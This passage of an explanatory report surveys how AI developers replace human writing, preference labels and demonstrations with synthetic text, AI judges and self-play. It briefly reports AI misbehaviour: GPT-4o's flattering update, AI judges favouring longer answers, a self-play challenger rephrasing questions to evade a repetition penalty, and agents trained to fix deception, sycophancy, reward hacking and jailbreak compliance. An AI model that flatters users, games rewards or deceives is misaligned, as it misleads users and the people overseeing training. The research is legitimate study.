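Another vendor, DatologyAI, reports that a model with 3 billion weights trained on the company's rewritten web text beat one with 8 billion trained on Cosmopedia, an open set of synthetic textbooks. However, Cosmopedia is a weak baseline, since it scored only 10.33 in Niklaus and colleagues' tests.

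The number of articles also understates how much human writing went into SYNTH. PleIAs built the question-writing model from Google's Gemma 3, and the answer-writing model learned from a leading commercial model's answers. Gemma 3 and the commercial model had both learned from large amounts of human text, and what they learned could reach the SYNTH models through the generated answers.

### Doing without a stronger model

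A small company can train its model on text generated by a stronger one. The developer of the strongest model doesn't have that option, so it needs to know whether a model can learn anything from its own rewrites of its training text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much real text can be replaced with rewrites. Starting with only 200 million tokens of web text, they had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrite each document up to 32 times. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and rewrites together. It predicted unseen web text as well as if it had trained on 1.48 times as many real tokens. The benefit had almost stopped growing by 32 rewrites per document.

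They did better by cutting each document into pieces and having Llama write a passage of reasoning to connect each piece to the next. The resulting long documents raised the figure to 1.80, so the generated text was equivalent to about 160 million tokens of new human writing. If text requirements grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, this would cover about eight months of growth.

Llama had already learned from much more text than the model it was helping, so some of the improvement could have come from Llama's knowledge. Kim and colleagues think this isn't the main reason, because the improvement was larger for a model five times the size, which had less to learn from Llama. They also cite an experiment in which Llama became better at answering factual questions by training on its own rewrites.

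In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the generator only on the same collection of documents as the final model. The generator learns how related documents differ and then writes new ones. For example, it might write a programming tutorial based on a research paper. The final model trains on the old and new documents together. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) attributes the resulting improvement to better use of the same data, since ordinary training treats each document separately and misses many of the connections between them.

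In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train models without any human text. One model writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and a second model learns to predict their output. The first model receives a reward when training on a program's output would push the second model further in the direction it has recently been learning. Programs that are too easy to predict or that print random noise receive almost no reward.

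With more computing power, the second model became steadily better at predicting English text, images and music, although it had trained on none of them. Progress was much slower with programs drawn from a fixed random distribution. Human data still played a small part, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking predictions on web text and DNA. They also tried several reward formulas before picking this one.

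General structure, such as copying and nesting, carries over from programs to English. Practice on random programs can't teach a model that Lima is the capital of Peru. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts "contingent information", and their method isn't designed to supply it.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) combines a similar idea with ordinary training. The model first learns to predict patterns on a grid whose cells change according to simple rules, and then trains on human text. The patterns worked better than web text as a first stage. The long-term aim is to pretrain only on synthetic data and then fine-tune the model on a small, carefully chosen set of human texts to teach it meaning. Those texts could come from what people have already written.

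### What only new writing can supply

For subjects that people have written about at length, a developer can probably manage with the text it has already collected. Another explanation of photosynthesis, for example, would add very little to a large model's training data. The developer can also rewrite pages it would otherwise discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99.

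None of these experiments is the removal test, which for text would compare large models trained on an ageing archive plus synthetic text with large models that also received everything people had written since. The closest result is the factor of 1.80 that Kim and colleagues measured, but they tested a model thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, with text from a single collection.

Rewriting fails most obviously with recent events, because articles written before an election don't contain its result. To fill such gaps in SYNTH, PleIAs added 130 documents on recent events, its own models, and AI research published after its copy of Wikipedia was made. These were only 0.2% of the source documents, but the pipeline couldn't have generated their contents from the rest.

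Some of this information doesn't need a human author. Instruments record the weather, and a model could write a match report from the score and a video, though an interview still requires a human witness. People will keep writing news for other people, so a developer has to collect or license it but rarely has to commission it. Going without recent news would leave a chatbot out of date but would do much less harm to AI research, which depends more on current software manuals than on election results.

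Skills that nobody has written down are a bigger obstacle. A synthetic textbook on bookkeeping can explain published rules, but it can't describe how an experienced accountant notices that a client is hiding something unless accountants have described it somewhere in the training text. PleIAs found gaps even in well-documented subjects and filled them with text that was already online, adding articles on law, medicine and chemistry and 3,727 Wikibooks pages, mostly on cookery and other practical matters. For a skill with no written record, a developer has to pay an expert to demonstrate or explain it, or let a model learn it through practice.

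New research methods are also missing from the archive, but their effect on automation depends on who invents them. If people invent them, AI systems need those people to publish, and would lose access to new human research if the papers stopped. AI systems that invent a method themselves can write their own account of it and run experiments to check it, though at first there would be no human explanations to learn from.

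## Experiments that replace human preference labels with AI feedback

A developer with all the text it needs still has to teach a model which of two answers is better. Since 2022, researchers have tried using a model instead of people to make these comparisons. The models that judged answers in the early experiments were far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments' designs show how much human work remains after a model replaces the human labellers.

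### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using human labels of which answers were harmful. Instead, they wrote a "constitution" with 16 principles for each of the method's two stages.

Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using human labels. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then picked a principle at random and told the assistant to criticise its answer against that principle and rewrite it. The new answer advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this until they had four revisions for each prompt, then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

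In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then received a multiple-choice question based on one principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became the label, so the label reflected how strongly it favored one over the other. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way. This stage is the original example of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

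Crowdworkers found the assistant trained with AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human feedback. It was also almost never evasive when asked sensitive questions.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of its labels. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model produced the rest by imitating examples.

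The comparison with human feedback wasn't quite fair. Workers had given the older harmlessness labels under instructions that led them to reward evasive answers. For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, which put the assistant trained on the old labels at a disadvantage. The mismatch is also a good argument for constitutions, because a developer that changes its mind about what it wants can edit a principle in a minute instead of collecting a new batch of human labels. When too much training made the new assistant preachy and prone to stock phrases of reassurance, rewriting the principles seemed to help.

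### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, which left open how the two kinds of label compare on the same task. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared them on summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones.

The researchers had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, relabel pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model. People ranked the trained models' answers without ties. The baseline in the table is the small model before reinforcement learning, and the adjusted figures estimate the results if both answers were equally long.

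| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted for length | Helpful replies | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On the third task, people rated 88% of the replies harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

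Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI estimate is based on GPT-4's 2023 prices and includes asking about every pair twice. The human estimate is based on a general labelling service, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a doctor's or a lawyer's judgement.

In the main experiment, the judge was much larger than the model being trained, so the small model might only have been learning a better model's preferences. Lee and colleagues checked this by using a small judge, and people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. They also had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. For helpful replies, the judge in this setup was the same model before training, and people preferred the result 66% of the time, so a model could improve a little using its own judgements.

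Lee and colleagues still used human labels to choose how to word the question to the judge. They tried many wordings and used the one that led the judge to agree best with people on a few thousand labelled examples.

### Models that reward themselves

Training a model that judges its own answers might also make it a better judge, which could improve the next round of training. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

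Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on 3,200 demonstrations written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written the scoring examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer out of five three times. It then trained directly on pairs of its best and worst answers to each prompt, without a separate reward model.

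| | First model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (first model = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Score on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model got better at judging, although it received no more human rankings after the first round. But only the second and third models learned from self-given rewards, so the experiment covered just two rounds of this training. Answers more than doubled in length, and a judge biased toward long answers would score them higher whether or not they were better. Human evaluation confirmed the ranking of the models, but the researchers did it themselves and tested only 50 instructions. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off.

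The new prompts also came from a model outside the loop, Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human preference comparisons.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler loop that needs no scoring instructions. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the model gives one answer a probability of 2% and another 1%, the first earns about 0.69 (ln 2) more reward. Training on this reward makes the model more consistent and has worked better than using a trained reward model in some reasoning tests. That makes sense where the model is right more often than wrong, but on questions of taste the loop can only strengthen the model's existing preferences.

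### How much of the gain comes from a stronger model

Open-source developers had reported large gains from AI feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many of these developers used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations for the first training step and the stronger GPT-4 to judge answers in the second. The second step might have looked good only because it was the first time the model being trained had learned anything from GPT-4.

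Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4 provide both the demonstrations and the feedback. When a model was first trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations, AI feedback could raise its win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But simply training on GPT-4's demonstrations worked as well or better for every base model they tried, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that brought little or no improvement. Results were similar when Claude supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback.

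They explain this with a toy problem in which all possible answers are ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers fall around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback tells the student which of its own answers are better, but if nearly all of them are mediocre, it rarely has an excellent one to learn from. Copying the teacher brings it directly to around the 80th percentile.

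The developer of the strongest model has no better teacher to copy. It has to find the better answers among its own model's attempts, so the model can improve only as far as the judge can identify them. The 66% that Lee and colleagues found is closer to this situation. Sharma and colleagues expect feedback to be useful when the student sometimes beats the teacher and the labels are good. They also warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people find judging answers much easier than writing them, while getting a comparison from a model may cost more than getting an answer.

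One side experiment bears on how long preference labels stay useful. Mistral 7B, a small model, won 71.1% of its test comparisons after training on labels for its own answers and 68.5% after training on labels for Llama 7B's answers, a difference about as large as chance would produce. But the two sets of labels had a lot in common, because one answer in every pair came from the teacher model. Still, developers may be able to reuse labels for another model's answers more than their preference for fresh labels would suggest.

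### What judges get wrong, and what people get wrong

The order in which answers appear affects AI judges' choices. Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair of answers in both orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, and so a different answer, in 18% of cases. The smallest version did so in 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always chose the first position and the smallest the second. Averaging the results from both orders removes most of this bias but requires judging each pair twice.

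The wording of the scoring instructions also affects how closely a model's judgments match people's. Yuan and colleagues asked the same model to score answers on a five-point scale using two different sets of instructions. Its rankings of answer pairs matched people's 65.1% of the time with one set and 26.6% with the other, probably because the second set led it to give many pairs the same score.

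It would be easy to conclude that human labels are the safe choice, but people disagree a lot. Two annotators comparing Reddit summaries agree about 73% to 77% of the time. Suppose each annotator, independently, matches the majority view with probability q. They agree if both match it or both miss it, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 75% between annotators then means that q, the chance that a label matches the majority, is about 0.85. Even a judge that always predicted the majority correctly would match a single annotator's label only 85% of the time. PaLM 2 Large managed 78%, which Lee and colleagues point out is as good as the agreement between people. But they measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator felt confident, and people probably agree more often on those.

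Annotators' separate ratings of two answers can contradict their own choice of which is better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), ratings and rankings conflicted in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. A developer that collects ratings may therefore end up with a different model from one that collects rankings, whether the labels come from people or AI.

Human approval can also be a poor guide to a good answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The ratings were real human preferences, but a user told that her business plan is brilliant may well click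 thumbs-up and regret the plan a year later. An AI judge that predicted her rating perfectly would also reward the flattery.

### Sharing the work

Since people and models make different mistakes, combining their labels could work better than using either alone. Lee and colleagues tried this in the simplest way, by training a reward model on both sets at once. People preferred the result to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that chance could explain. The AI labels covered the same dataset as the human ones, so this was a poor test of their main advantage, that AI can label far more data. Lee and colleagues suggest two better designs: using many more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI feedback first and then asking people about the improved model's answers.

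*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes another way to divide the work, in which a small model learns from the labelled examples and then labels a much larger unlabelled set as a cheaper substitute for human annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI labels as a biased estimate of the probability that a person would prefer one answer over another, and cites recent work on correcting the bias with a limited number of good human labels.

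A small set of human labels can help correct a bias in a much larger set of AI labels. Suppose an AI judge labels a million pairs and picks the longer answer in 70% of them, while people who label 2,000 of the same pairs pick the longer answer in 60%. Collecting more AI labels would only repeat the error, but the developer can detect it by comparing the judge's labels with the 2,000 human ones, and can then adjust all million. People still supply labels under this arrangement, but the number needed grows with the number of biases to correct rather than with the amount of training.

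### Rubrics

Rubric-based rewards came after AI preference labels. Lambert explains that they extend reinforcement learning to fields where no program can check the answer. An accountant's rubric for a question about a lease might give five points for the right liability, three for the right discount rate and two for an explanation the client can follow. A judge model scores each item. An answer with the right liability and a clear explanation but the wrong rate earns 7 out of 10, and training makes such answers more likely than ones that earn 5.

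The instructions that worked well for Yuan and colleagues were an early rubric of this kind. It gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and it applied to any question. Developers now need many rubrics because each one they buy from experts applies to a single task.

A model could write these rubrics too. It would have to get both the facts and the weights right, and the weights, such as how much clarity counts compared with accuracy, depend on what clients want. To find out whether model-written rubrics are good enough, a developer could train one copy of a model on expert rubrics and another on model-written ones, then have experts grade both copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Comparing the rubrics side by side would be less reliable, because a reader may not notice that the model left out an item if she hasn't thought of it either.

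### Automated alignment researchers

In the experiments above, people designed the training method and a model supplied the labels. By 2026 models were designing the method as well. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that finds and fixes safety failures such as sycophancy with minimal human intervention. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a much larger study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

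They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a way of training the model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared their scores. For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

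(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls more than an ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the goal). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. In Anthropic's summary, the deception scores are 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers. But the researchers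 had one attempt each, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 methods, so part of that score is luck.

No one had to label new answers. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from the agent or another stronger model, or that used a larger model to make data. Of the 1,601 methods, 74% trained the model on its own outputs, often with labels assigned by fixed rules.

The agents still relied heavily on earlier human work. People had chosen or built the benchmarks, which defined what counted as deception or sycophancy. People had also written most of the research that the agents drew on, and it evidently mattered. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% followed the same 2023 paper, and in a single trial without the literature review, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Giving the agents a new human idea to start from, however, made no difference.

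Benchmarks may still need human input. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model as tasks become too easy, and that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark yet. Someone first has to notice the new behavior and judge it to be a failure.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours, its best dataset had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The dataset had only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

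The 2,400 examples did not replace Anthropic's whole effort, because the early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5 also optimised its data against Petri, an automated audit in which a model simulates difficult conversations, and the 65% is a score on that same audit. The audit covers ten failures, with separate checks for a few side effects. It does not measure whether people enjoy talking to the model or find its advice useful, which is what most preference labels are about.

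### Predicting people and overruling them

An AI judge can predict which answers people would prefer, or its verdict can replace theirs. Lee and colleagues mostly used AI feedback in the first way. They chose the prompt wording that best matched human labels, and had people decide which model was better. Bai and colleagues used it in the second way for harmful answers. Their feedback model applied written principles instead of predicting crowdworkers' votes, which moved authority from the crowdworkers who would have given thousands of labels to the few people who wrote the principles. Bai and colleagues admit that they picked the principles ad hoc, and think a wider group should choose them in future.

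An AI judge can reasonably be used either to predict what people would prefer or to apply the developer's own decision about how the assistant should behave. A developer may decide, for example, that its assistant should tell users unwelcome truths even if they would vote against it, as the flattering version of GPT-4o suggests they might. But the developer needs to know which use it is relying on, because a prediction, unlike a decision, can be wrong about what people prefer. If it believes the judge is predicting people's preferences, and the judge's labels have gradually diverged from them, the developer has overruled its users without meaning to.

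This kind of error is a problem for the removal test, which doesn't count the need to ask people what they want. A company could stop asking, measure steady progress using AI judges, and appear to have lost nothing. It would discover the loss only if people measured the progress.

Developers can look for problems with an AI judge without collecting new human labels. They can keep a set of old human comparisons out of training and test each new judge on it. They can also compare judges from different model families, swap the order of answers, and watch for answers that grow longer or repeat stock phrases. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, answers grew longer, a warning sign, even as agreement with human rankings increased.

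However, old human labels can mislead. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels, one on labels from a simple prompt and the other on labels from a detailed prompt that asked the AI judge for reasoning. The first predicted held-out human labels more accurately (77.9% versus 74.2%). But when they used each reward model to train a summarizer, people preferred the second summarizer's output 59% of the time. A developer relying on the old labels would have chosen the worse reward model. This is only one comparison, but the same problem can arise elsewhere because training produces new answers that the old labels don't cover. Old labels also don't reflect later changes in people's preferences, and judges from different model families may all have learned the same outdated preferences from the same web pages.

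To detect drift reliably, a developer therefore has to collect new human judgments, but not many. Suppose AI judges prefer a new model to the old one in 65% of comparisons. If people make 1,000 of the same comparisons blind and prefer the new model in 55% of them, the 10-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 3 points. At five minutes per comparison and the $111 an hour that Mercor advertises, this would cost a little over $9,000.

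The developer could also mix some old pairs of answers in with the new ones. If people now choose differently on the old pairs, their preferences have changed and the judge is out of date. If they choose as before but disagree with the judge about the new pairs, the judge is failing on answers unlike those it was tested on. The first problem needs new labels or a new principle, but a better judge might solve the second without either.

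## Experiments that replace human demonstrations with self-generated practice

With a verifiable reward, a model can practise without human demonstrations by trying many answers and learning from those that pass a program's check. This approach first succeeded in board games, where the rules determine who has won.

### Learning a game from its rules

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

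AlphaZero uses a neural network that starts with random weights. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore. The search produces a second, better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, z, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

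(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part falls as the network predicts results more accurately, and the second as its move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The network learns to pick at once the moves it previously needed a search to find. The next search then starts from a better network and finds better moves still, so the search provides the example that human games would otherwise have provided.

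Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, using more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The chess copy overtook Stockfish, a champion program with hand-crafted rules for judging positions, after four hours of training. When fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It had also discovered the 12 openings people play most often.

Self-play in a board game has two advantages that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. A program can use the rules to score every game correctly with very little computation, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so practice never becomes too easy. But the skill AlphaZero acquired was narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

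### Practice with checked answers

For language models, a verifiable reward can take the place of the rules of a game. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason without any worked solutions. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared final answers with the correct ones, ran code against tests, and checked that the model had separated its reasoning from its answer. The training did not prescribe how the model should reason.

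On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it answered each problem 16 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer during training as it began to recheck steps and try alternative approaches.

In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Nobody had to grade the attempts, but DeepSeek still needed problems with known answers or tests. It credits the result to hard questions and a reliable checker as well as computing power.

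R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began with several thousand curated examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuned the model on a wider range of text, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

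| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat comparisons won (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After the curated examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Released R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The model trained on the curated examples was worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The final R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME but was far better at conversation. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language because people find such answers easier to read, although this slightly lowered its scores. The human input that R1-Zero lacked was mostly about what users like.

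### Why practice uses up its problems

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. It calculates an advantage for each attempt from its reward r:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare.

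If all 8 attempts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, which is why a model learns nothing from tasks it always passes or always fails. If the model solves a problem with probability q, the chance that a group of 8 contains both a success and a failure is

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

This is 90% when q is 25%, but only about 8% when q is 1% or 99%. AlphaZero always had a harder opponent to practice against because its opponent improved along with it. Mathematics problems stay equally difficult as the model improves, so a developer has to keep buying harder ones or have a model write them.

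### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle is based on a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might reverse a list and double each number, turning 1, 2, 3 into 6, 4, 2. Depending on the puzzle, the model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a particular output, or write the program from examples. The system runs the program in Python to get the right answer, and rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.

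The model also received a reward for writing puzzles of suitable difficulty. It received 0.75 for a puzzle it solved in 25% of attempts, 0.25 for one it solved in 75%, and nothing for one it always or never solved. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one puzzle to start with, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The researchers tried the method on several models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an Alibaba programming model with 7 billion weights. It gained 5.0 points on coding tests and 15.2 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on programs. Its average across the two subjects was 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. But in mathematics alone it scored 39.1, while a similar model trained on 484,000 curated examples scored 45.8.

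Larger models gained more from the method. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the puzzles, the smallest model stopped improving, while the larger two were still getting better after 200 training steps.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the checking program. It uses two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The challenger gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the label. Huang and colleagues report that the method raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning.

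In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of R-Zero's creators, later ran the loop for longer. The solver's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.17 at the start to 49.10 in the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth.

One cause was that the challenger wrote more and more nonsensical questions, such as ones that left out a condition or contradicted themselves. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to assess 200 questions from each round, and it rated 76.5% as valid in round one and 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, since these should be moderately difficult, but answers to meaningless questions also tend to vary. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid.

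The labels deteriorated too. By round ten, the solver's most common answer, which served as its training label, was right for only 2.06% of the valid questions.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions were doing harm by training two solvers on different versions of a 1,273-question set. One solver trained on the original set, which contained 507 invalid questions, and averaged 46.54 after training. The other trained on a version in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions, and averaged 49.91.

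The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types of exercise made up 17% of the solver's training questions in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero penalised repetition but detected it by looking for shared wording, so the challenger could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same exercise.

Before the loop begins, Li and colleagues' improved version, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions. It also uses a frozen copy of the original model to detect repeated exercises. After ten rounds, it scored 51.92, or 5.75 points above the original model. Its best score in the first five rounds was already 51.64, so the later rounds preserved the gain but added little.

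R-Quest also depends on GPT-5.6-Sol, which checked whether the solver's first training questions were valid and supplied the answers. The developer of the strongest model might have to get these checks and answers from people. Other loops also use outside help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the challenger a few human examples, and *Socratic-Zero* (2025) starts from a small set of problems and uses a frozen teacher model. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

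Training can still be unstable when a reliable program checks the answers. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study by Lin in which a coding model's accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though a program had checked its answers. Common ways of limiting how far training can change a model did not prevent the collapse.

### Practising on real software

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that models need outside material to practise on. They compare a model without it to someone who could learn only from a Python interpreter, who might master the language but would never find out what real software contains. In their method, SSR, a model receives real software projects, plants bugs in them and then tries to repair the bugs.

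When planting a bug, the model also weakens the project's tests so that they no longer catch it. The missing tests then tell the model what its repair has to achieve. Automatic checks confirm that tests which passed on the original code fail after the change, and that every altered file contributes to the bug. A bug that fails these checks earns −1, and one that the model always or never repairs earns −0.8. If the model repairs it in a share s of attempts, the reward is

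1 − 1.8s.

A bug that the model repairs 10% of the time earns 0.82, while one it repairs half the time earns 0.10.

SSR started from CWM-sft, a version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues trained both skills together instead of in separate rounds. SSR raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the SSR model scored higher than a copy that practised in the same projects on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or curated.

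When given simple instructions, the model planted one-line bugs and learned little from them. Telling it to delete larger pieces of code or undo changes recorded in a project's history worked better. The programmers who made those changes had therefore unknowingly helped create its practice material. Training also worked better when the model kept producing new bugs than when it reused bugs from earlier self-play.

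In 2026, researchers applied similar loops to other kinds of practice. The model in *Dr. Zero* writes questions that require several searches, then learns to answer them using an outside search system. The model in *Tool-R0* writes tasks that involve calling software tools, in domains the researchers specify. In *MM-Zero*, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that accepts images, improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after five. This is encouraging, but R-Zero's decline became severe only in later rounds.

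These loops create tasks within existing environments. SSR comes closest to building its own, because the model works out how to run each project's tests and writes the program that reads the results. But the projects came packaged with everything they needed to run. Such preparation takes work, which is partly why developers pay specialists for environments.

| System | Starting point | What scored the practice | What came from outside the loop |
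|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Rules of the game | The rules, and the design of the network and search |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Known answers and code tests | Pretraining text, problems with answers or tests |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 models | Python | Pretraining text, three puzzle formats, one trivial program |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | The solver's most common answer | Pretraining text, the choice of mathematics |
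| R-Quest | Qwen3-4B-Base | The solver's most common answer and its verdicts on validity | The same as R-Zero, plus labels from GPT-5.6-Sol |
| SSR | CWM-sft | Software tests and consistency checks | Earlier training data, real projects and their histories |

Almost everything in the last column existed before practice began, so in the removal test a company could keep it and lose only whatever new problems, projects or labels people would have added.

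### New abilities or more reliable ones

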